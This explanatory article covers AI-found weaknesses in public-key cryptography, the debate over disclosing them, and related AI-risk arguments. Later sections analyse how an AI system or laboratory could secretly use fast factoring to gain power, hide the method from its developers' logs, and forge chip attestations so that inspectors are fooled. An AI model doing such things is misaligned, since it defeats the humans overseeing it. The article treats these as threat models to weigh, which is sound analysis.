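OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which referred to them on 2 December. ABC News covered the news that day in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected* (2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are keeping their methods secret and plan to finish moving their own systems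 to post-quantum schemes in the first half of 2027.

The two companies wrote that NIST's post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses, and recommended them as the remedy. The affected schemes are therefore probably among those the standards replace, namely RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves. The move away from P-256 makes elliptic curves the most likely, but neither company ruled out RSA.

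They also described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the description could fit a cheap attack that the two companies and the government believe nobody else has, as well as one that costs billions of dollars per key.

### Testing a claim without seeing the method

The simplest way for a laboratory to prove that it can factor the challenge number RSA-2048 would be to publish the factors, which would not reveal its method. Anyone could multiply them and check the result in a fraction of a second. RSA Laboratories generated its challenge numbers on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, so it is unlikely that anyone stole the primes.

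One factorization wouldn't show how much computing the attack needs. It might have taken the laboratory a year with 100,000 chips, which would be a historic result but wouldn't endanger ordinary websites. Testers should therefore generate new moduli and set a deadline. If a laboratory received 100 of them and returned all the factors within a day, it would have needed less than 15 minutes per modulus on average, with whatever hardware it had.

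The laboratory must not supply the moduli, since anyone can multiply two primes and then announce the factors. A dishonest tester could also pass the primes to the laboratory. One remedy is for several rival testers to each contribute moduli. Another is a protocol that Boneh and Matthew Franklin published in 1997, which lets several computers generate an RSA modulus together without any of them learning its factors.

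Testers could ask for signatures instead of factors. If the laboratory signs a message of the testers' choice with a key it has never held, it can break that key, but it may do so by undoing the public exponent without factoring $N$. To check for factoring specifically, the testers would have to ask for the primes or for square roots modulo $N$.

### Why the hash of a title was easy to guess

Someone can prove that they had a document at a certain time by publishing its hash then and the document later. Anyone can check that the two match. A laboratory could do this with the factors of RSA-2048 or with a paper describing its method. The hash proves nothing until the laboratory publishes the document, and even then it proves only that the laboratory had the document, not that the paper is correct. A dishonest person could also publish hashes of many predictions and later reveal only the one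 that came true.

On 29 or 30 November, somebody used a hash to show that they knew the title of Anthropic's main paper, but accounts differ on who it was. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, names Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom Anthropic had briefed. Freedom Bunker names Kobeissi and reports that Michael DeBono posted the right title less than an hour later. Hoskinson and Kobeissi may both have posted a hash of the title. In that case, DeBono's guess, which Zvi dates to 7:10 on Monday morning, came less than an hour after Kobeissi's post but at least seven hours after Hoskinson's.

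DeBono found the title without reversing the hash function, by using the AI models Gemini and Fable to produce plausible titles and hashing each one until the result matched. The title was long, but it consisted of standard technical terms, such as "quasi-polynomial" and "cyclotomic rings". Someone who knew that the paper was about quantum algorithms and lattices could predict most of them.

A guess has to be exact, since one missing hyphen changes the whole hash. But if the uncertainty comes down to ten choices of wording with eight options each, there are $8^{10}$, or about a billion, possible titles, which a single graphics chip can hash in seconds.

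The standard precaution is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and to reveal the number with the text. With a 256-bit number, someone who guessed the right title would still have to search through about $10^{77}$ possible numbers to confirm it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

If a laboratory factored a real certificate authority's key, it could not safely publish the factors, because anyone could then forge certificates. It could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that it has the factors without revealing them.

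Take the toy modulus 3233 again. A tester picks a secret number, say 100, and sends its square, $100^2 \equiv 301$. The laboratory knows that $3233 = 61 \times 53$ and can use this to find a square root of 301, for example 1808. It can't simply send 1808, because the tester could then compute

$$\gcd(1808 - 100,\ 3233) = 61.$$

The laboratory therefore picks a random number, say 50, and sends only its square, 2500. The tester flips a coin. On heads, the laboratory has to reveal 50, and the tester checks that its square is 2500. On tails, it has to reveal the product of 50 and 1808, which is 3109 modulo 3233, and the tester checks that

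$$3109^2 \equiv 2444 \equiv 2500 \times 301 \pmod{3233}.$$

A cheat who can't find a square root of 301 can prepare for one of the two questions but not both, so each round has a one-in-two chance of exposing the cheat. After 20 rounds with new random numbers, the cheat's chance of passing them all is about one in a million. The tester never sees 1808, only random numbers or 1808 multiplied by a random number. The proof also shows that the laboratory can factor the modulus, since anyone who can find square roots of random squares can factor it.

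This kind of proof covers one modulus and doesn't show how much computation the factoring took. Google attempted more with the zero-knowledge proof for its elliptic-curve circuit. It said the proof was meant to let third parties check the estimate without "leaking sensitive attack details", as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026). *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, by extrasmall0, reports that Aaronson noted nobody had announced a mathematical result in this way before.

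A laboratory could do the same for a factoring program. It would first publish a hash of the program combined with a random number. Testers would then send it a new modulus, and the laboratory would prove that the hashed program factors this modulus in a stated number of steps. The order matters because a program written after the modulus arrives could contain the factors. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the program, so it would be practical only if the method were fast. The proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it, as Trail of Bits' forged proof showed.

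### Publish, warn or stay silent

Once a laboratory is convinced that a break is real, it has to decide whom to tell. It could publish the method, warn people without giving details, or stay silent until the vulnerable systems have been replaced.

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. In the summer of 2026 Daniel Simon, a well-known quantum researcher at Amazon Web Services, posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely linked to lattices. Aparna Gupte and two colleagues published a theorem that was an obstacle to his approach. Simon revised his paper in October, but his critics have not withdrawn their result, and PostQuantum's *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) left its advice on migration unchanged. If Simon's employer had kept the draft secret and issued only a warning, people might have abandoned sound schemes because of an argument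 that doesn't appear to work.

On 20 November, before the rumours peaked, Chris Peikert argued in Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* that uncertainty about what AI can break "does real damage", because it makes it harder to decide which schemes to trust and can prompt needless changes. CIRG wants laboratories to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent attacking each.

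Willison (2026) quotes Green's argument from July that AI had become good at cryptanalysis at an ideal time, because standards bodies were still choosing among new schemes. The argument works well for a candidate like HAWK, which its designers could withdraw without harming users. It doesn't work for RSA, because replacing everyone's keys would take years and attackers could use a published method in the meantime.

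OpenAI and Anthropic chose to warn about their unpublished findings without giving details, which gives defenders time and attackers little to copy. They argue that other laboratories could find the same weaknesses, and they cite Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries.

The drawback is that people who don't know what is broken can't tell what to replace first. Valsorda, for example, had to guess from official wording that 256-bit curves were the problem. If he is wrong, people who switch to RSA as a stopgap may be moving to the weaker scheme.

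Even a vague warning helps attackers a little, because they learn from it that there is something to find. This may matter more for AI systems than for people. Claude, for example, made no serious attempt on seven-round AES until a researcher pressed it. Anyone using a model to attack elliptic curves or RSA after 2 December has a good reason to keep it trying.

A laboratory could reduce these problems by naming the affected scheme and key size, stating roughly what resources the attack requires, and backing the claim with a zero-knowledge proof. Defenders would then know what to replace, but attackers would also know where to look, and nobody can say in advance how much that would speed them up. Google's experience suggests that withholding details protects less when similar work is already public. In the forum thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Marcel Tiepelt wrote that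 he didn't find Google's figures so surprising, because a published estimate for RSA had reached similar magnitudes a year earlier.

The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest when a few manufacturers can fix it before anyone else learns of it. That worked for ROCA, whose discoverers gave the industry more than eight months. It is unlikely to work for RSA, because the US deadline for replacing RSA signatures in the most important federal systems is the end of 2031, and a secret that lets its holder impersonate almost any website is unlikely to last that long. News of the lattice papers leaked within about two weeks, even though they were harmless and only a small group had seen them.

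Hackers could also steal the method. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of five levels on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, which would leave them exposed to state-backed hackers. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify the report. The two companies have since said that they tightened security around their most capable models. They also found weaknesses independently of each other, which shows how quickly a secret can lose its value.

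Telling only the government is also a problem because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, which gives it a reason to want some weaknesses left unfixed. In this case, however, it pressed for faster repair.

### The argument over Anthropic's silence

Anthropic's handling of the lattice papers drew criticism because the papers endangered nobody. The mathematician Elliot Glazer wrote that Anthropic and the others who kept the secret for weeks had "caused unnecessary panic", in a post that Zvi quotes. Aaronson didn't understand why the company hadn't released the main paper as soon as the rumours started. (He was also a target himself. Critics called him a rumour-monger, and he answered that he had only refused to lie when readers asked him directly.)

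Knodel thinks the commentators should have waited for the disclosure. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a CIRG member, told NPR that companies with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because schemes become trusted by surviving such attacks. His argument supports the research more than the delay. Zvi replies that critics blamed Anthropic for what other people had written, and that they wrongly took the harmless lattice result as proof that nothing else was going on.

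Anthropic had a good reason to wait at first, because outside cryptographers needed time to check the papers and a false alarm about ML-KEM could have slowed the move away from weaker schemes. That reason became weaker once people were talking about RSA-2048. Kobeissi answered the main question about the papers when he briefly remarked that the result did not concern RSA, and Anthropic could have said the same days earlier.

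But Anthropic may already have known about the other weaknesses by then. The companies date their discoveries only to "recent months" and won't give a more exact timeline. If Anthropic did know, saying that its lattice result did not affect RSA or elliptic curves would have been accurate, but many people would have taken it to mean that those schemes were safe.

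## How the scenario is used in arguments about AI risk

Writers on AI risk use fast factoring as an example because a single mathematical method would let whoever had it break into other people's computers. They argue from it that AI could become dangerous without warning, and that whoever controlled such an AI could exploit it in secret. Sceptics cite cryptography based on factoring as evidence that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would be unable to solve some problems. Several proposals for controlling AI also rely on cryptography and would fail if it were broken.

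### Danger without new hardware

Cryptographic schemes usually weaken a little at a time, so people have years to replace them. The blogger jstpst (2026), in *I think it's plausible LLMs weaken cryptographic assumptions*, gives the example of the hash function MD5, which people began to abandon long before it failed completely. But language models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, and jstpst thought they might weaken a scheme very fast. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) made a longer version of the case in September. After the official warnings of December, Zvi drew a general lesson, that AI will gain abilities nobody expected by routes nobody anticipated. Filled out a little, their argument is:

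1. Some dangerous abilities consist only of knowing a method, and factoring large numbers is one of them.
2. An AI system could discover the method by doing mathematics on computers that already exist.
3. Regulators watch things like chip purchases and scores on known tests, which might hardly change before the discovery.
4. So an AI could gain a dangerous ability before anyone was ready for it.

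The usual reply is that AI has beaten only schemes that few people had studied, or RSA in special settings, while factoring has withstood expert study since 1977. AI Frontiers answers that there are fewer experts than people imagine. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers, and perhaps a few hundred for any one family of post-quantum schemes. AI models can follow up every lead, including the tedious ones. Green, on A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, likewise thinks too few people have analysed even RSA for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

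The reply also looks weaker than it did in July. McEliece, the oldest post-quantum encryption scheme, dates from 1978, a year after RSA. AI Frontiers reports that an attack published in August 2026 reduced the estimated work needed to find a McEliece key to below NIST's security thresholds, and that its discoverers acknowledged help from AI with their proof. The estimates are preliminary, and nobody can run the attack, because even the lowest of those thresholds represents about as much work as searching for an AES-128 key. Still, researchers had studied McEliece for nearly fifty years without finding the attack. The undisclosed weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December also affect cryptography in everyday use.

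AI Frontiers expects laboratories to train models specifically for cryptanalysis. In reinforcement learning, a program automatically checks whether the model succeeded, and a recovered key is easy to check. Trainers can start with weakened ciphers and gradually strengthen them, which works well for AES because they can add one round at a time. Factoring is less suitable because existing methods already factor small moduli, so a model could be rewarded for running the quadratic sieve. To get a new method, a trainer would have to reward only programs that beat the best known one, and there would be no success to reinforce if the model never produced such a program. jstpst suggests instead training a model on huge amounts of correct mathematics generated by ordinary programs, but reports no experiment.

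The public would also probably get no warning. A winning entry in Epoch AI's factoring challenge would be a clear sign of progress, but a laboratory that wanted to keep its method secret wouldn't enter. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) rates the public evidence on a scale from "low" to "confirmed" and changes its rating only when there is proof. On 28 November the rating was "low". This is a sensible way to judge rumours, but it can't detect an unpublished method.

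The argument applies fairly well to factoring, provided a fast method exists, but less well to other dangers. Factoring is unusual in that an AI can check its answer instantly, the computers it needs are already running, and the public keys it would attack are online. Making a new pathogen requires laboratory work, which takes time and leaves traces. An AI discovery in factoring would therefore be good evidence that other attacks on software and mathematics could come as a surprise, but much weaker evidence that biological attacks could.

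### Keeping the method secret

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, a member of the forum where NIST discusses post-quantum cryptography asked whether people could train AI to break cryptographic schemes. The post, by Doge Protocol (2023), in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, suggested preparing for a future in which only "a select few actors" could do this. AI Frontiers adds that intelligence agencies have tended to keep such breaks to themselves, so a laboratory that made one might have to swear secrecy and the public might never find out. The full argument has several steps:

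1. One laboratory, state or AI system can factor RSA keys, and nobody else can.
2. It uses this ability to read messages and forge signatures.
3. Nobody notices for a long time.
4. The victims have nothing else to protect them.
5. So the holder gains lasting power over everyone who relies on RSA.

A polynomial-time method may be too slow at 2,048 bits, but an expensive method could still be useful. Suppose factoring each key costs 10 million dollars, about four billion times less than the earlier estimate for RSA-2048 at Lu's prices. A state with a billion dollars could then factor a hundred keys. If it chose the keys of certificate authorities and the keys that large software companies use to sign updates, it would expose most internet users. Criminals couldn't afford that, and an AI system acting without permission would have to take the computing time from somebody who might notice.

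The holder also needs access to the traffic. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* recounts Edward Snowden's disclosures that the NSA tapped undersea cables, in some cases kept entire days of raw traffic, and could divert internet connections to its own servers. An agency like that would already have the recordings and the network position it needed, but a laboratory or an AI system would not. They would have to start with attacks that work from anywhere, such as logging in to servers whose administrators use RSA keys, and could then use those servers to reach others.

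History offers some evidence on how long such a secret can last. The Allies read German Enigma messages for much of the Second World War, and the British kept this secret until 1974. During the war, the Allies sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane to a convoy they already knew about so that the Germans would blame the plane. In 1974, IBM's designers of the Data Encryption Standard knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack on ciphers, but kept quiet after talking to the NSA. Academics didn't publish the method until around 1990, about 16 years later. They caught up with Cocks's secret version of RSA in only four years. Since OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses in recent months, no laboratory with a similar model should expect to be the only one with such a secret for 16 years.

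Nobody can detect an eavesdropper who only decrypts recordings, but forging a signature on a live connection risks exposing the factoring method. If each forged connection had, hypothetically, a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would reach about 50% after 7,000 connections. Someone who wanted to keep the method secret could therefore spy on selected people for years but couldn't impersonate every bank at once.

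An AI system would also have to hide the method from its own developers. The evidence would be in their logs, but they might not find it among so much text. Claude, for example, produced about a billion tokens while working on seven-round AES. A person reading at normal speed would need about 25 working years to read that much, so the developers would probably use another AI to search it.

Once the victims find out, they can change their cryptography. An army can hand out symmetric keys by courier. Most organizations are much slower, and AI Frontiers cites a NIST figure of 10 to 20 years for a new algorithm to come into general use. Lasting power would come mainly from what the holder did in the meantime. Malware installed with a forged update stays on the machine after the manufacturer replaces its RSA key, and the holder keeps any documents it has stolen.

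Gwern's list also suggests that a state might gain less from fast factoring than it seems, because agencies already have many other ways in. The NSA has intercepted computers in the mail to plant hardware, obtained private keys through legal orders and promoted a random number generator with a backdoor. (Gwern also mentions factoring numbers that many systems share, but he probably means computing discrete logarithms modulo widely shared Diffie–Hellman primes, where one large computation makes many connections easy to break.) He concludes that the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. Fast factoring would help most against careful targets with no known software flaws, and it would help a small laboratory more than an agency that already has these other tools.

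The evidence therefore supports the view that fast factoring would give a serious but temporary advantage to a state that already runs large surveillance programmes. There is less support for the idea that a laboratory or an AI system could gain lasting control directly from a factoring method, because it would also need access, time and some way to stay ahead of rivals.

### Does hardness limit a superintelligence?

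Some people think complexity theory rules out extremely powerful AI. Gwern's essay replies to a version by the technology writer Ramez Naam, which it reconstructs as a chain of premises. In shortened form they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are in hard complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Nobody can solve large cases of such problems.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
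4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards, and these have small effects in the long run.
5. So even very intelligent AI systems will change little.

Naam's example is an AI that designs its own successor. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% of the AI's own level. Gwern objects that the AI could match its own level by copying itself. The AI could also use more computing power, which Naam's calculation holds fixed.

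Gwern rejects each of the premises. NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case, and practical tasks are often easier. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, programs have solved an 85,900-city case exactly and come within 0.0474% of the shortest route for a world map of 1.9 million cities. Small advantages also add up when agents compete. Gwern calculates that a 2016 chess program should beat Magnus Carlsen, at his best, in about 94% of games and about 99.8% of five-game matches.

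Gwern's argument is convincing as a reply to Naam, but much of it doesn't apply to factoring. A delivery company can accept a route that is 0.05% too long, but an attacker who knows a 1,024-bit prime to within 0.05% has only about its first 11 bits, and Coppersmith's method needs about 512. The attacker can't count on an easy case either, because RSA software picks its primes so that typical keys are hard to factor. Gwern also suggests changing the problem, which does work against RSA. An attacker who can't factor the modulus can look for a bug in the server and steal the private key.

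lazygraduatestudent, who describes himself or herself as studying complexity theory, takes a middle position in a reply to Gwern. Many problems really are hard in practice and there are theoretical reasons to expect it, so AI may never predict chaotic systems very well. But this wouldn't stop an AI from killing everyone. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Complexity no bar to AI* similarly calls complexity "a decent heuristic" for real difficulty, while *10 quick takes about AGI* says that it gives no practical limits on what AI can do.

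The best opposing argument comes from Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) complains that arguments about superintelligence rest on a word with no technical definition. Hardness does have one, and it applies to every possible program. He proposes that people who want to contain AI build the obstacles out of hard problems, as cryptographers do, so that an intelligent attacker would face the same difficulty as a stupid one.

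Adams is right that intelligence doesn't remove every limit. Without a shortcut, a machine that tries $10^{18}$ keys per second needs about ten trillion years to try all $2^{128}$ keys of AES-128, no matter who programmed it. But an intelligent attacker would look for a shortcut. Only a proof could rule one out, and no such proof exists for any cryptosystem in common use.

Adams's argument also relies on NP-hard problems, and factoring is probably not one of them. Even if it were, that would guarantee only that some moduli are hard to factor, while RSA needs typical moduli to be hard. Adams wrote in April that serious people were mostly not worried that strong AI would make cryptography obsolete. Within three months Claude had broken HAWK's security claims, and by December the NSA was urging immediate migration. Neither event disproves anything in complexity theory, but cryptography was his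 main example of an effective obstacle.

A deeper problem with using factoring to contain a superintelligence is that the evidence for its difficulty comes from human attempts. Good mathematicians have failed to find a fast method, but a superintelligence would be better at mathematics than they are.

### Safeguards that rest on the same mathematics

Adams would put hard problems to work as safeguards, and many existing safeguards already depend on them. George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the iPhone, makes this point from the other side. Writing as geohot, in *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm*, he lists control over "what software iPhones have to run" among the things that a fast factoring method would end, and he looks forward to it. Applied to AI, the argument is:

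1. People who govern AI need to know which software a computer is running and who can open a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
2. They rely on digital signatures and public-key encryption for this.
3. AI might find a way to break those schemes.
4. So progress in AI could disable the means of controlling it.

Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that a data centre runs only approved software. The chip maker has put a private key in each chip and signed a certificate for the matching public key. In a process called attestation, the inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip hashes the software it has loaded, signs the hash and the random number together, and sends back the signature. The random number prevents the data centre from replaying an old answer.

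Someone who can factor the chip maker's certifying key can create a certificate for their own key. They can then write a program that imitates a chip and signs the hash of the approved software, whatever the machine is doing. An inspector working over a network cannot tell the difference. AMD's server processors, for example, sign attestations with elliptic-curve keys, but the company certificates above those keys use 4,096-bit RSA. The attacker could be the company under inspection, or an AI system that already controls enough of the data centre to replace its answers to the inspector.

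Encrypted model weights carry the same risk as old encrypted mail. If a laboratory encrypts the weight file's symmetric key with an RSA public key, a thief who copies the file and the encrypted key can decrypt the file after factoring the modulus. The theft might not matter if the model is several years out of date by then.

RSA is easier to replace in AI systems than on the web, because a handful of companies make AI chips and train the largest models, and they can switch to hash-based signatures without waiting for billions of users. Inspectors can also visit a data centre, measure its electricity use and remove chips for testing. A laboratory can encrypt its model weights with a symmetric key kept in a hardware module, and use no public-key encryption. Software flaws are a more immediate danger, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder on that computer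 can copy them without breaking any cipher.

The dependence argument is therefore a good reason to replace RSA in these systems early, but it doesn't show that control of AI is impossible, since people could rebuild these safeguards from symmetric ciphers and hash functions. AI Frontiers quotes Bruce Schneier's view that aliens who knew enough mathematics could break public-key schemes, but that symmetric ciphers are so messy that he can't imagine the same happening to them. Green also thinks that much greater intelligence probably won't break them.

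### Testing by friendly attackers

The same AI systems can help defenders by finding weak schemes before anyone uses them. Green thinks that, in the best case, people will gain real confidence in the mathematical problems that survive. He also hopes that if AI systems ever make serious progress against symmetric ciphers, they will be able to design stronger ones. Anthropic similarly described its July attacks as cryptography research "working as intended" that builds trust by stress-testing algorithms.

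This kind of testing is affordable. In 2023 NIST accepted 40 candidates into the first round of its competition for additional signature schemes. Spending $100,000 on each, the reported cost of the HAWK attack, would come to $4 million, which is very little compared with the cost of replacing a widely adopted standard. A search that found nothing wouldn't prove a scheme secure, but it would show that a search of known size had failed to break it.

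For schemes already in use, the benefit depends on how quickly people can replace them. AI Frontiers argues that public-key encryption could become unusable even if secure schemes exist, because attacks might arrive faster than replacements. Suppose that a new scheme stays secure for $M$ years on average after people have adopted it, and that replacing a broken one takes $T$ years. In the long run, the share of time people spend relying on a broken scheme is

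$$\frac{T}{M + T}.$$

| Average secure life of a scheme | Replacement takes 15 years | Replacement takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 33% | 6% |
| 10 years | 60% | 17% |
| 5 years | 75% | 29% |

The secure lives in the table are invented, but the 15-year replacement time is the middle of the range that AI Frontiers gives. If AI shortened a scheme's secure life from 30 years to 5, people who could replace it in two years would still be better off than they are with slow replacement today. Combining two schemes also helps. If each were broken a third of the time and the breaks were unrelated, both would be broken only a ninth of the time. But the breaks might be related, because one AI system might break both schemes.

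Green's optimism depends on at least some of the new schemes surviving. He allows that AI might instead undermine all the known hard problems, which would leave people in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt.

### Life with a trusted intermediary

AI Frontiers suggests that any mathematical structure simple enough to let two strangers agree on a secret may also be simple enough for an eavesdropper to exploit. RSA, SIKE and the other schemes with known weaknesses would then be early examples of a general rule. This is speculation, and fast factoring wouldn't establish it, because elliptic curves, lattices and codes use different structures. But the article is useful because it works out who would gain power if the rule were true.

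An intermediary would already share one secret key with the browser and another with the website. When someone opened the site, the intermediary would create a new key and send it to both, encrypting each copy with the key it shared with the recipient. Browsers could still show a padlock, and people might receive their first key on a physical card, much as a SIM card already holds a secret shared with a phone company.

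The intermediary could read everything, though, and a government could order it to. In the 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls with a key that the government could obtain. Few people adopted it, partly because they could use public-key software instead. People in Minicrypt would not have that option, and the company that issued the cards could also cut them off or demand proof of identity.

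AI Frontiers recommends building such a system in advance and dividing the intermediary's role among companies in several countries. For example, the browser could choose the key itself and split it into five shares, any three of which are enough to recover it. Take the key 7 and work with remainders on division by 11. The browser picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and computes

$$f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x^2$$

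for $x = 1$ to 5. The shares are 1, 1, 7, 8 and 4. It sends one share through each company, and the website recovers the key from any three of them. With the first three, the calculation is

$$f(0) = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 3 - 3 + 7 = 7.$$

Two companies that compare their shares learn nothing about the key, because every possible key is still consistent with those shares. A court could force enough companies to cooperate only if three of them were in its country. AI Frontiers concedes that this protects people less than today's end-to-end encryption, which doesn't require them to trust any company.

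### Forecasts of a break

Hotz makes the boldest forecast that has a published argument behind it. He writes that it is "just a matter of time before AI finds a polynomial time factoring algorithm". He thinks the method may be only a few AI models away and expects it within "a decade or two". He isn't neutral, since he says public-key cryptography enforces class divides and calls on anyone who finds the algorithm to publish it.

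Hotz's reasons don't fully support the confidence he expresses. He points out that nobody proved primality testing to be in P until 2002. But programs had been quickly testing whether large numbers are prime since the 1970s, using methods that make random choices, so the proof changed little in practice. By contrast, nobody has a fast classical factoring program of any kind. Hotz also believes that ordinary computers can do everything quantum computers can at about the same speed. He suspects that some trick would let them simulate a quantum computer efficiently, but he doesn't describe one.

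Forecasting sites have hosted questions about RSA-2048 that don't mention AI. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will the prime factors of RSA-2048 be known before 2030?* stood at 12% on 9 May 2026, before the July attacks and the November rumours. *Will the prime factors of RSA-2048 be known before 2040?* stood at 26% on 2 July 2025. Both markets require someone to provide the factors, so a secret break wouldn't count.

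The Metaculus question *When will it cost less than $1000 to calculate the private key* (2020) concerns a 2,048-bit RSA key. In October 2024, the median answer of 40 forecasters was July 2040, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 2031 to 2058.

Metaculus' *Will it cost less than $1000 to calculate the private key*, a related question about 2030 alone, stood at 25% in December 2024, with 112 forecasters. That is hard to reconcile with Manifold's 12%. If anyone could break a key that cheaply, somebody would almost certainly have published the factors of RSA-2048, so the cheap attack should be less likely than the published factorization. The questions differ slightly in date and the forecasts are more than a year apart, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on either number. Many of these forecasters were probably thinking of quantum computers rather than AI.

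Crude estimates of the chance of finding a fast factoring method depend heavily on the assumed search effort. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first success after a run of failures. After 49 years without a fast method, it gives about a 2% chance for the next year if people keep searching at the same rate. If AI could fit ten years of expert searching into one, the chance would be 17%. The rule treats every year of searching as equally useful and assumes that success will come eventually, so its estimates are too high if no fast method exists.
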